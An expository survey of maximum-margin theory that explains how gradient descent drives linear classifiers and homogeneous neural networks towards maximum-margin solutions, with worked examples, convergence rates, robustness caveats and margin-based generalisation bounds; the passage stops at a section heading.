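# Maximum-margin solutions, generalisation and robustness in gradient-trained classifiers

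## What is a margin, and what is it supposed to predict?

The margin of a classifier on a labelled example measures how far the example falls on the correct side of the classifier's decision boundary. It is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and near zero when the decision is close. The idea became prominent in the 1990s with the support vector machine. It gained new importance from 2017, when researchers proved for simple models that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, moves towards classifiers with large margins even though the training objective contains no term for the margin. Other theorems link large margins to low error on new data. Together, these results offer a possible explanation of why trained networks work outside their training set.

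### Classifiers, errors and losses

A binary classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and gives it one of two labels, +1 or −1. The classifiers in this field compute a real number, the score, and use its sign as the predicted label. A linear classifier computes the simplest kind of score. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the products to get w·x, where w is the vector of weights. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more, and w is perpendicular to it. Many linear classifiers also add a constant b, the bias, so that the boundary need not pass through the origin. As Larsen and Schalburg note in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025), one can handle b by adding a special feature to the input, and much of the theory leaves it out.

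The training error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The test error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same distribution wrong. A classifier generalises when low training error comes with low test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains why the two errors can differ. If someone fixes a classifier before drawing the data, its training error is a fair estimate of its test error. But a learning algorithm uses the sample to choose its classifier, so the training error evaluates the classifier on the same data used to fit it.

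Counting errors gives the algorithm no slope to follow, so training minimises a smooth substitute, the loss. Write m for the score times the true label. The exponential loss on an example is e^(−m), and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Both shrink towards zero as m grows, and neither reaches it. At m = 0 they are 1 and 0.69; at m = 2 they are 0.135 and 0.127; by m = 5 they agree to within about half a per cent. Gradient descent lowers the total loss L by repeated steps,

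w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)),

where the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and the learning rate η scales the step.

Training data are separable when some classifier in the model class labels every example correctly. If a linear classifier has more input dimensions than training examples and the data are separable, infinitely many directions of w fit every example. Vardi (2022) stresses in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that only some of these directions generalise. Large neural networks are in the same position because they are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable weights than training examples. Zhao recounts how Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to real inputs and found that deep networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, while test accuracy stayed at chance.

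A perfect fit to the training set is therefore weak evidence that a network will generalise. If networks trained on real labels do well on new data, something must steer training towards the fits that generalise. Researchers call this implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to select one kind of solution among the many that fit the data, even though the training objective doesn't explicitly favour it.

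### Raw and normalised margins

For a binary classifier, the margin on an example (x, y) is the label times the score, or y(w·x) for a linear classifier. This is the m used in the losses. With several classes, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls this difference the class margin or logit margin. The margin on a training set is the smallest margin among its examples.

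Two points in the plane illustrate this. Let x1 = (2, 1) have the label +1 and x2 = (−2, 3) the label −1, and suppose the boundary must pass through the origin. The weight vector (1, 0) gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of −2, so both margins are 2. The vector (0.96, −0.28), which also has length 1, tilts the boundary slightly. Its margin on x1 is 0.96 × 2 − 0.28 × 1 = 1.64, and its margin on x2 is 1.92 + 0.84 = 2.76. Although its margin on x2 is larger, a classifier's overall margin is its smallest margin on any example, so the second vector has an overall margin of 1.64, compared with 2 for the first.

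Now double the vector (1, 0) to (2, 0). Both margins rise to 4, the exponential loss summed over the two points falls from 0.27 to 0.04, and no prediction changes anywhere in the plane. Raw margins are therefore useless for comparing classifiers until one fixes the scale of the weights. The normalised margin does so by dividing by their Euclidean length ‖w‖:

| Weight vector | Length | Margin on x1 | Margin on x2 | Smallest normalised margin |
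|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (0.96, −0.28) | 1 | 1.64 | 2.76 | 1.64 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The loss cannot replace this number, because which classifier has the lower loss depends on the length. The tilted classifier has the lower exponential loss at length 1 (0.257 against 0.271), but the straight one has the lower loss at length 2 (0.037 against 0.042).

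For a neural network, the division has to account for depth. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L, for some fixed power L. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, point out that many common networks are homogeneous without bias terms, including fully connected networks with ReLU units (units that replace negative numbers with zero). For these networks L is the number of layers, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies the output by eight. Lyu and Li therefore divide the smallest margin by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights. The size of the weights can also be measured by norms other than Euclidean length. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, define the margin with respect to any chosen norm, and the classifier with the largest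 margin under one norm need not have the largest under another.

The maximum-margin solution is the classifier whose smallest normalised margin over the training set is as large as possible. For linear classifiers, the hard-margin support vector machine finds it. Larsen and Schalburg credit the method to Cortes and Vapnik (1995), and its usual form is

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

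Minimising ‖w‖ with the smallest raw margin fixed at 1 is equivalent to maximising the smallest raw margin divided by ‖w‖. Sutherland (2025) derives this in the lecture notes *Implicit Regularization and Margins*. Rescaling w doesn't change the ratio, so we can choose the scale at which the smallest raw margin is exactly 1. The ratio is then 1/‖w‖, which is largest when ‖w‖ is smallest.

In the two-point example, the solution is w = (0.5, 0), which gives both points a margin of 1 and a normalised margin of 1/0.5 = 2. This is the largest normalised margin possible for a boundary through the origin. For any w = (w₁, w₂) of length 1, the weighted average of the two margins, with weight 3/4 on x1 and 1/4 on x2, is 2w₁, which is at most 2. The smaller margin cannot exceed this average, so it is also at most 2. When no linear classifier separates the data, a soft-margin support vector machine allows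 some margins to fall below 1 and adds a penalty for each shortfall.

### When the margin is a distance

"Margin" can also mean a different quantity, the input-space margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, call the smallest such distance over the training set the robustness margin. This distance is defined by the position of the decision boundary, not by the size of the weights.

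For a linear classifier through the origin, the normalised margin and the input-space margin are the same number. Take a correctly classified example (x, y) and move the input by δ. The score changes by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖ in size by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Reducing the margin y(w·x) to zero therefore requires a move of length at least y(w·x)/‖w‖, and a move of exactly that length is enough if it is in the direction −yw, straight towards the boundary. With the weight vector (0.96, −0.28), the shortest path from x1 = (2, 1) meets the boundary near (0.43, 1.46), after 1.64 units. With (1, 0), the boundary is the vertical axis and both points lie 2 units away.

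The maximum-margin classifier is thus also the linear classifier that tolerates the largest Euclidean perturbation of every training point. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates an older result from robust optimisation, due to Ben-Tal and colleagues, that the most robust, maximum-margin and minimum-norm classifiers coincide for any norm used to measure perturbations, provided the weights are measured in the dual norm. For example, if an attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε, the score can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so that sum replaces ‖w‖.

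Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) observe in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if the bias term b is handled by appending a constant 1 to every input, the maximum-margin problem penalises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard support vector machine penalises ‖w‖² alone. Only the standard version maximises the distance to the boundary in the original input space, because the appended 1 is fixed.

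In a nonlinear network, the normalised margin need not equal the distance to the boundary. A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, but a network's score can change faster in some regions than in others. A score of 2 that falls by 1 per unit of distance reaches zero after 2 units, while one that falls by 10 per unit reaches it after 0.2. Lyu and Li note that the normalised margin divided by a Lipschitz constant (a cap on how fast the score can change as the input moves) is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. The true distance may be much larger, and a network with a smaller normalised margin may be more robust. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that in some two-layer ReLU networks the bias towards large margins leads to fragile classifiers even when robust ones exist for the same data.

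*The Price of Robustness* (2026) distinguishes generalisation bounds that combine a score margin with a measure of the score function's complexity from those based on distance in input space. It also uses the average distance to the decision boundary over the data distribution, whereas other work uses the minimum over the training set. The term "large margins" can refer to any of these quantities.

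### Four different predictions

Claims about margins often conflate several kinds of success. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) notes that "robust" learning has several related meanings, from tolerance of outliers to resistance to imperceptible pixel noise. Four predictions in work on margins need to be treated separately.

One prediction is low test error on new examples from the same distribution. This is the prediction the classical theorems address. Zhao warns that worst-case generalisation bounds do not deal with adversarial robustness or distribution shift.

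The margin is also supposed to predict resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to change the prediction. For a linear classifier, the margin equals the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, so a perturbation smaller than the margin cannot change the prediction on any training point. This guarantee does not extend to test points, which may lie closer to the boundary.

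The two-point example gives some reason for caution about using margins to predict tolerance of wrong training labels. Suppose x2 is wrongly labelled +1. The best boundary through the origin then has the unit weight vector (0.45, 0.89), a turn of 63 degrees from (1, 0), and its normalised margin is 1.79 on both points. That is nearly as large as the margin of 2 with the correct labels, so the error would be hard to detect from the size of the margin. Fitting every training label, including the wrong ones, is called interpolation, and whether it does harm depends on more than the margin.

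The last is accuracy after distribution shift, when new data follow a different distribution from the training data. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) counts the resulting error separately from ordinary generalisation error. Suppose the first coordinate in the example records the brightness of a medical scan, and the hospital that supplied the training data happened to scan its sick patients on the brighter scanner. The classifier (1, 0) relies on brightness alone. Its margin of 2 on the training data would not predict its accuracy in a hospital with one scanner, where brightness no longer indicates who is sick. Brightness is then a shortcut, a feature that helps to fit the training labels but does not reliably predict labels on new data.

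### The margin argument

In its simplest form, the argument is that gradient descent yields a classifier with a large margin, and classifiers with large margins generalise well, so the trained classifier generalises well. Vardi makes this argument for logistic regression (a linear classifier with the logistic loss), where Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin direction on separable data. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) also treats the margin, together with the norm that training implicitly favours, as controlling generalisation in this setting.

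The argument is valid only if "large" means the same thing in both premises, and it may not. Gradient descent approaches the largest margin that the data allow, whereas the generalisation theorems require a margin that is large relative to the size of the inputs, for a given number of examples. Multiplying all the inputs by ten raises every margin tenfold without improving accuracy, so Larsen and Schalburg state their bounds in terms of the margin divided by the radius of a ball that contains the data. In the two-point example the longer input has length 3.61, so the best possible ratio is 2/3.61, or about 0.55. On another data set the best possible ratio might be 0.001, and the theorems would then guarantee very little about the maximum-margin classifier that gradient descent approaches.

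Both premises are weaker for neural networks. Lyu and Li prove that training a homogeneous network leads towards a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, which meets the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum but may not be the optimum. Vardi adds that nobody yet knows whether the margin bounds for networks are tight enough to apply at realistic sample sizes. People also extend the conclusion from low test error to robustness. Smorodinsky and colleagues call it "widely hypothesized" that margin maximisation protects against adversarial perturbations, but they cite proofs that it does not in some settings.

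## Why does gradient descent approach a maximum-margin solution, and how fast?

For a linear classifier on separable data, the training loss has no minimum, so gradient descent never settles on final weights. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues explains why, and later theorems extend parts of it to neural networks.

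### The theorem for linear classifiers

Soudry and colleagues assume that some linear classifier separates the data, and that the slope of the loss shrinks like e^(−m) when the margin m is large, as it does for the exponential and logistic losses. They also assume a constant learning rate small enough for the loss to keep falling, but the starting weights can be anything.

It helps to fold the label into the input and write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, so that the margin on example i is w·zᵢ. With the exponential loss, each step of gradient descent adds this vector to w:

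η Σᵢ e^(−w·zᵢ) zᵢ.

Let u be any vector that separates the data, so that u·zᵢ > 0 for every i. Every term of the update then has a positive component along u, so the update is never zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if every margin grows without limit.

Suppose the direction of w settles while its length grows. In the update, an example with normalised margin 2 is weighted by e^(−2‖w‖), and one with normalised margin 3 by e^(−3‖w‖). At ‖w‖ = 10, the example with the smaller margin has 22,000 times as much weight. In the long run, only the examples with the smallest normalised margin, called the support vectors, matter.

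Late updates are therefore sums of support vectors with positive coefficients, and their total grows much larger than the starting weights and early updates. If ŵ is the limiting direction, rescaled so that its smallest margin is 1, then ŵ = Σ αᵢzᵢ, where αᵢ ≥ 0 for the support vectors and αᵢ = 0 for every other example. These are the KKT conditions of the hard-margin support vector machine. That problem is convex, so ŵ is its optimum.

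The same argument gives the speed. If w = ŵ log t, a support vector has margin log t, so its contribution to the update is scaled by e^(−log t) = 1/t. Steps of size 1/t add up to about log t, which is consistent with the assumed growth. The contribution of an example with ŵ·zᵢ = 2 is scaled by 1/t², which has a finite sum over all steps, so that example cannot change the limiting direction.

This reasoning assumes that the direction converges. For the full proof, Soudry and colleagues substitute w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t) into the update rule. They show that the residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. Dividing w(t) by its length gives the rates. For almost every data set, the direction differs from the maximum-margin direction by order 1/log t. The smallest normalised margin falls short of its maximum by the same order, while the loss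 falls like 1/t. A simple construction shows that these rates are essentially the best possible under the theorem's assumptions.

The direction the weights approach depends on the optimiser. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum to gradient descent did not change this direction, but Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, led to a different one.

### A run on the two-point data

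The two-point example from the previous section shows how slow 1/log t is. There z₁ = (2, 1) and z₂ = (2, −3), and the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Take gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps, with the exponential loss summed over both points and weights that start at zero. The weights then obey

dw₁/dt = 2e^(−2w₁) (e^(−w₂) + e^(3w₂)),

dw₂/dt = e^(−2w₁) (e^(−w₂) − 3e^(3w₂)).

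The second weight converges to the value where e^(−w₂) = 3e^(3w₂), which is w₂ = −(ln 3)/4 ≈ −0.27. Substituting this value into the first equation gives w₁ ≈ (1/2) ln(7.02t), which grows without bound.

| Time t | Weights | Loss | Angle to (1, 0) | Smallest normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | near (0, 0) | 2 | 26.6° | 1.34 |
| 1 | (1.05, −0.23) | 0.22 | 12.2° | 1.74 |
| 10 | (2.13, −0.27) | 0.025 | 7.1° | 1.86 |
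| 1,000 | (4.43, −0.27) | 0.00025 | 3.5° | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | (7.88, −0.27) | 0.00000025 | 2.0° | 1.96 |

The error in the second weight never disappears, so the angle shrinks only because the first weight grows, which it does logarithmically. Halving a small angle therefore requires roughly squaring the training time, and reaching one degree would take about 6.6 trillion units of time. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the loss falls a thousandfold, but the normalised margin rises by less than 2 per cent.

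Soudry and colleagues point out that, because of the gap between the two rates, the margin can still be improving when the training loss is tiny, so a flat loss curve is a poor reason to stop training. Validation loss is also a poor guide. If the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the logistic loss on that example grows with the length of w, like log t, even though no prediction has become worse.

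They illustrate this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. The linear theory predicts this rise in loss. The fall in error is weaker evidence for very long training, because the error had already reached 9.1 per cent by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07 per cent of its training images. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with no training errors left, the validation error fell only from 8.92 to 8.9 per cent.

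### The early phase

Most of the turning in the two-point run happens early. The angle falls by almost 20 degrees in the first ten units of time and by about 5 degrees in the next million. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) finds the same pattern in simulations and tries to explain it without taking time to infinity.

Bao assumes that inputs have length at most 1 and writes γ for the largest normalised margin. The proof tracks the cosine of the angle between the weights w and the maximum-margin direction. If the cosine starts out negative, the weights first move until it no longer is. The average of the examples, weighted by their share of the gradient, then turns w towards the maximum-margin direction until the cosine reaches a ceiling that depends on the data. This ceiling is at least γ, and about √γ for favourable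 data sets.

This guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.1, even √γ is only 0.32, an angle of 72 degrees. The bound on the time needed to raise the cosine by Δ is doubly exponential, with a term exp(2Δ/(κγ²)) inside another exponential, where the constant κ is at most γ. For γ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.05, the inner exponent is at least 100, which gives more steps than any computer could run. Bao proves a lower bound of the same form with different constants. The simulated classifiers align far sooner and far more closely than the theorem guarantees, and Bao lists a better ceiling as an open problem.

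### Larger steps

The learning rates used in practice are often too large for the theorem of Soudry and colleagues to apply. Neural networks commonly train at the "edge of stability", where the loss goes up and down from one step to the next but falls over longer stretches. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that for linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss and any constant learning rate, the direction of w still converges to the maximum-margin direction at rate 1/log t. Their proof requires that the support vectors span the data and that each has a positive coefficient αᵢ. The part of w along ŵ grows without bound, and the part at right angles to ŵ settles at a fixed value, as w₂ does in the two-point run.

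Wu and colleagues show that large steps can make training diverge under the exponential loss. The exponential and logistic losses nearly agree on large positive margins but differ sharply on misclassified examples. At a margin of −10, the slope is about 22,000 for the exponential loss and just below 1 for the logistic loss. A step that overshoots can therefore lead to a much bigger one under the exponential loss.

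Wu and co-authors showed in 2024 that the unstable phase ends within a number of steps proportional to the learning rate η. In *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) found that for two-dimensional data, the limit on the number of steps does not depend on η once η is large, and they conjectured the same for every dimension. In *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, Wen, Wen and Teng (2026) disproved the conjecture. For n examples in d dimensions with a small enough fixed margin, the worst-case length of the phase grows like (log η)^k, where k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2.

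The extra logarithms arise because different examples dominate the gradient at different times. An example with a large margin contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the other examples determine the updates. Those updates can slowly shrink its margin until it contributes substantially again, and the loss can then rise even though the classifier labels every example correctly. Each additional example involved in this process can multiply the length of the phase by another factor of log η, provided the data has an additional dimension for it.

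A short unstable phase allows very large learning rates. Wen and colleagues choose η = exp(aT^(1/k)) for a run of T steps, where a is a small constant, and prove that the final loss is at most (C/T) exp(−aT^(1/k)) for another constant C. With three examples in three dimensions, k = 1 and the bound shrinks exponentially in T. With 1,000 examples in 1,000 or more dimensions, k is 998 and a million steps make T^(1/k) only 1.014, so at realistic sizes the bound is little better than 1/T. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) also proves faster convergence in any dimension. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) obtains an exponential rate without entering the unstable regime, by using a schedule of increasing steps.

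Those results concern the loss. The direction of the weights converges slowly mainly because the gradient vanishes as the loss does, and longer steps can compensate for this. In the two-point example, dividing the gradient by the current loss turns the first equation into dw₁/dt = 2. The weights follow exactly the same path, but w₁ reaches 7.88 after about 4 units of time, compared with a million for ordinary gradient flow.

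In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson and colleagues (2019) proved that such aggressive steps improve the rate for linear models from 1/log t, the rate with fixed steps, to log t/√t. Later work cited by Smorodinsky and colleagues improved this to 1/t, and then to an exponential rate with a method that also rescales the weights during training. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that the same methods could overshoot in a nonlinear network and switch off ReLU units permanently.

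### Homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li extended the argument to homogeneous networks, where L is again the power with which the output scales. Their main condition is that the training loss drops below a threshold at some point in training. The threshold is 1 for the exponential loss summed over the examples, and ln 2 for the logistic loss. When the exponential loss is below 1, each term e^(−qᵢ), where qᵢ is the margin on example i, is also below 1, so every margin is positive and the network makes no training errors. The theorem covers training from then on, but not how the loss gets that low.

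The normalised margin itself can go up or down over short periods. Lyu and Li therefore follow a smoothed version,

γ̃ = log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L.

The example with the smallest margin contributes the largest term to the sum of exponentials, so log(1/loss) is at most the smallest margin and at least that margin minus the logarithm of the number of examples. The weights grow without limit, so the difference between log(1/loss) and the smallest margin tends to zero when divided by ‖θ‖^L.

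To see why γ̃ never decreases under gradient flow, split the motion of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. Homogeneity determines the lengthening. Differentiating qᵢ(cθ) = c^L qᵢ(θ) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives ∇qᵢ·θ = Lqᵢ. It follows that

(1/2) d‖θ‖²/dt = L Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) qᵢ ≥ L × loss × log(1/loss).

If θ only grew longer, the loss would fall at least fast enough to keep γ̃ from dropping. Any turning reduces the loss further, and this extra reduction raises γ̃. With θ̂ = θ/‖θ‖ for the direction, Lyu and Li obtain

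d(log γ̃)/dt ≥ L ‖dθ̂/dt‖² / (d log‖θ‖/dt).

Both sides are non-negative, so the smoothed margin rises whenever the direction changes. It cannot rise for ever, because for a fixed length of θ the margins have an upper limit. There must therefore be moments at which the direction hardly moves relative to the growth of the weights, and Lyu and Li show that at these moments θ nearly satisfies the KKT conditions of the problem

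minimise (1/2)‖θ‖² subject to qᵢ(θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

As in the linear case, solving this problem maximises the normalised margin. The KKT conditions require θ = Σ λᵢ∇qᵢ(θ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and with λᵢ = 0 unless qᵢ = 1. For a linear classifier, ∇qᵢ is zᵢ, so the conditions reduce to those of the support vector machine.

Lyu and Li proved that every limit point of the direction is a KKT direction, but not that the direction converges to one. They constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for a class of functions that excludes endless oscillation. The class includes networks built from fully connected, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. For homogeneous networks in this class, the path of θ̂ has finite length, so the direction converges,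 and so does the normalised margin of every training example.

The weights grow even more slowly than in the linear case. Lyu and Li show that ‖θ‖ grows like (log t)^(1/L) in a network with L layers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their convolutional network had a normalised margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10^(−800).

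The proof covers ReLU networks only for gradient flow, whereas in practice they are trained with steps of finite size. For gradient descent with such steps, the proof requires the network's output to be a twice differentiable function of the weights, which a ReLU network's output is not.

### When the limit is not an optimum

For a network, the constraints qᵢ(θ) ≥ 1 are not convex, so a KKT point may be far from the best solution. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a simple example. A two-layer network with two ReLU units computes v₁[w₁·x]₊ + v₂[w₂·x]₊, where [a]₊ = max(a, 0). The two training inputs are (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1.

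Suppose the first unit starts active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second starts active on neither. An inactive unit has zero gradient, so the second unit never changes. The first must classify both inputs by itself, and it can do this only through the small coordinate they share, 1/4. Scaled so that both margins are 1, the limit is w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, with both weights of the second unit at zero. Its squared length is 8, so its normalised margin is 1/8.

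A better network uses one unit for each input and has a squared length of only 3.88, which gives a normalised margin of 0.258. The limit of gradient flow is not even a local optimum, because small changes that bring the second unit into use can shorten the weights while keeping both margins at 1 or more. If the shared coordinate is h instead of 1/4, the limit has squared length 2/h, while the two-unit network's is always less than 4, so the gap grows without bound as h approaches 0.

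The bad start in this example has a fixed positive probability under standard random initialisation. Most of Vardi, Shamir and Srebro's other counterexamples depend on a chosen starting point, and they do not estimate how far from optimal large networks end up. They also prove that fully connected networks without nonlinear units reach the global optimum at any depth. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the limit is a local optimum if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training example. That condition is not sufficient when units share weights, as they do in convolutional networks.

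### Two neurons and two points

Even when a network converges to the maximum-margin solution, it may do so very slowly. Logarithmic weight growth alone does not show that convergence is slow in the sense relevant to robustness. Robustness depends on the input-space margin, and a nonlinear network might move its decision boundary into place quickly while its weights are still growing.

Smorodinsky and colleagues solved a small case. Their network takes one number x and computes [w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊. The two training points are x = −1, labelled −1, and x = 1, labelled +1. The best decision boundary is x = 0, at distance 1 from both points. Once the average exponential loss is below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, which puts the boundary at x = 0. In this example, the maximum-margin limit is also the most robust network possible.

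Gradient descent with a small fixed learning rate has the same limit. Each unit specialises in one of the two points, and the boundary then lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows like ln t. The constant is zero only for a negligible set of starting points, so for almost every start the input-space margin approaches its optimum at rate 1/ln t and no faster, as in the two-point linear run. If the biases start at zero, as is common in practice, a network that classifies correctly begins with its boundary at exactly 0, and training pushes the boundary away before slowly bringing it back.

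Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with a standard random initialisation, and 2,368 of them reached a small loss. In about a tenth of those runs, the numerator tended to a value of at least 1. In such a run, the denominator must reach about 100 before the boundary is within 0.01 of the centre, which would take more than 10^40 steps.

Whether this slow rate matters depends on how close to the optimum one needs to be. Smorodinsky and colleagues' formula for the distribution of the numerator gives a median of about 0.38. In a typical run, the boundary is therefore about 0.05 from the centre once the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 1,000, and the network has around 95 per cent of the best possible margin. Smorodinsky and colleagues call the rate prohibitive and expect larger networks to do no better, since the same slow dynamics could arise in a part of them. This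 conjecture is reasonable, but their proof covers only two neurons.

### Networks that are not homogeneous

These theorems do not cover most modern networks, because bias terms and skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it) generally break homogeneity. Early experiments suggested that the conclusions might still hold. Lyu and Li saw the normalised margin rise during training in a convolutional network with biases. Ji and Telgarsky tracked the margins of all the CIFAR training examples in a DenseNet, which has both biases and skip connections, and found that they settled much as they did in a homogeneous network.

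If a network's output is the sum of a part that scales like ‖θ‖³ and a part that scales like ‖θ‖², the cubic part dominates as the weights grow, and the network behaves more and more like a homogeneous one. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) makes this precise for gradient flow on networks that are close to homogeneous. It shows that the smallest margin of the homogeneous part, divided by the matching power of ‖θ‖, stays above a fixed positive number, and that the direction of θ comes to satisfy the KKT conditions approximately.

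The same reasoning suggests that the maximum-margin tendency can change which parts of a network contribute to its output. Vardi points to a result that, for sums of homogeneous networks of different orders, training may favour solutions that discard the lowest-order part. That part's output grows more slowly as the weights are scaled up, so when the weights are large it adds less margin for the same increase in their size.

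## What does a large margin prove about a linear classifier's test error?

If a linear classifier has a large margin on most of a big enough training sample, its test error is probably low, however many dimensions the inputs have. The theorems behind this hold for every distribution of inputs and labels. Most of them also cover every linear classifier at once, so they apply to whichever one gradient descent produces.

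In this section, the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and the weight vector w has length 1, so the margin equals the normalised margin. For a ball of radius R, γ/R replaces γ in every formula.

### The standard bound

Fix a margin level γ > 0, and let p be the share of training points whose margin is γ or less. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every w of length 1 satisfies

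test error ≤ p + 2/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bartlett and Mendelson proved a bound of this form in 2002. The course slides *Foundations of Machine Learning Boosting* give the general version with these constants.

The proof first replaces the error count with the ramp loss, a continuous function of the margin. An example counts as an error if its margin is zero or negative, so a tiny change in w can switch its error from 0 to 1. The ramp loss is 1 for margins up to zero, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin γ, and stays there. Its average over fresh examples is at least the test error, and its average over the training set is at most p. The proof then bounds the difference between these two averages. Because w depends on the training data, the bound has to hold for every w at once, which makes it a uniform convergence bound.

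The gap between training and test performance depends on how flexible the set of classifiers is. Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility by how well the set can fit random labels. To calculate it, we give each of the n inputs xᵢ a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin, find the w that maximises the average of σᵢ(w·xᵢ), and take the expected value of that maximum over the coin tosses. If w must have length 1, the best w points along the sum Σσᵢxᵢ, so the maximum is the length of this sum divided by n. The expected squared length of the sum is Σ‖xᵢ‖², because the cross terms σᵢσⱼ average to zero. If each input has length at most 1, this is at most n, so the expected length of the sum is at most √n and the Rademacher complexity is at most 1/√n.

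The ramp loss changes by at most 1/γ per unit of margin, so applying it multiplies the complexity by at most 1/γ. A general theorem bounds the expected worst gap between the two averages by twice the resulting complexity, which gives 2/(γ√n). The last term of the bound accounts for the chance of an unusual sample.

This argument does not depend on the input dimension d, because a sum of n randomly signed unit vectors has a typical length of √n in any dimension. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, give this independence from dimension as the usual explanation of why support vector machines often generalise well even with a Gaussian kernel, which maps the inputs into an infinite-dimensional space.

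With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the main term is 2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.2. With δ = 0.05, the last term adds 0.012. The bound therefore guarantees a test error of at most about 21 per cent for a classifier that has a margin of at least 0.1 on all 10,000 points.

The calculation also shows that a margin of 0.1 is strong evidence that the labels depend systematically on the inputs. The smallest margin cannot exceed the average margin, and with random labels on n = 10,000 points, the best average margin is typically at most 1/√n = 0.01. A smallest margin ten times that size would therefore almost never occur with random labels.

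### When every point clears the margin

If p = 0, the main term improves from order 1/(γ√n) to order 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms. In the example, 1/(γ²n) is 0.01.

The improvement comes from the fact that a sample gives a more precise estimate of a classifier's true error when the classifier makes no mistakes on it. A fixed classifier with a true error of 1 per cent has a chance of 0.99^10,000, or about 10^(−44), of making no mistakes on 10,000 examples, so a perfect record on n examples limits the true error to a small multiple of 1/n. If a classifier gets a share p of the sample wrong, its true error is less certain, because that share varies from sample to sample by about √(p/n), which is 0.3 percentage points at p = 0.1 and n = 10,000.

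Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor published the first margin bounds for support vector machines in 1999. If all n training points have margin at least γ, the main term of their bound on test error is (ln n)²/(γ²n). If a fraction p of the points miss that margin, the main terms are p and the square root of that expression. In 2003 McAllester gave a bound that covers the range between these two cases by putting p inside the square root as a factor, a form now called a first-order bound. It also has a term of order √(ln n/n), which remains even when p = 0.

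Grønlund and colleagues removed that term and reduced the logarithm in the hard-margin case, where p = 0, to a single ln n. Their bound improved on the 2002 bound only when p was below 1/ln n, which is about 11 per cent at n = 10,000.

### The tight bound

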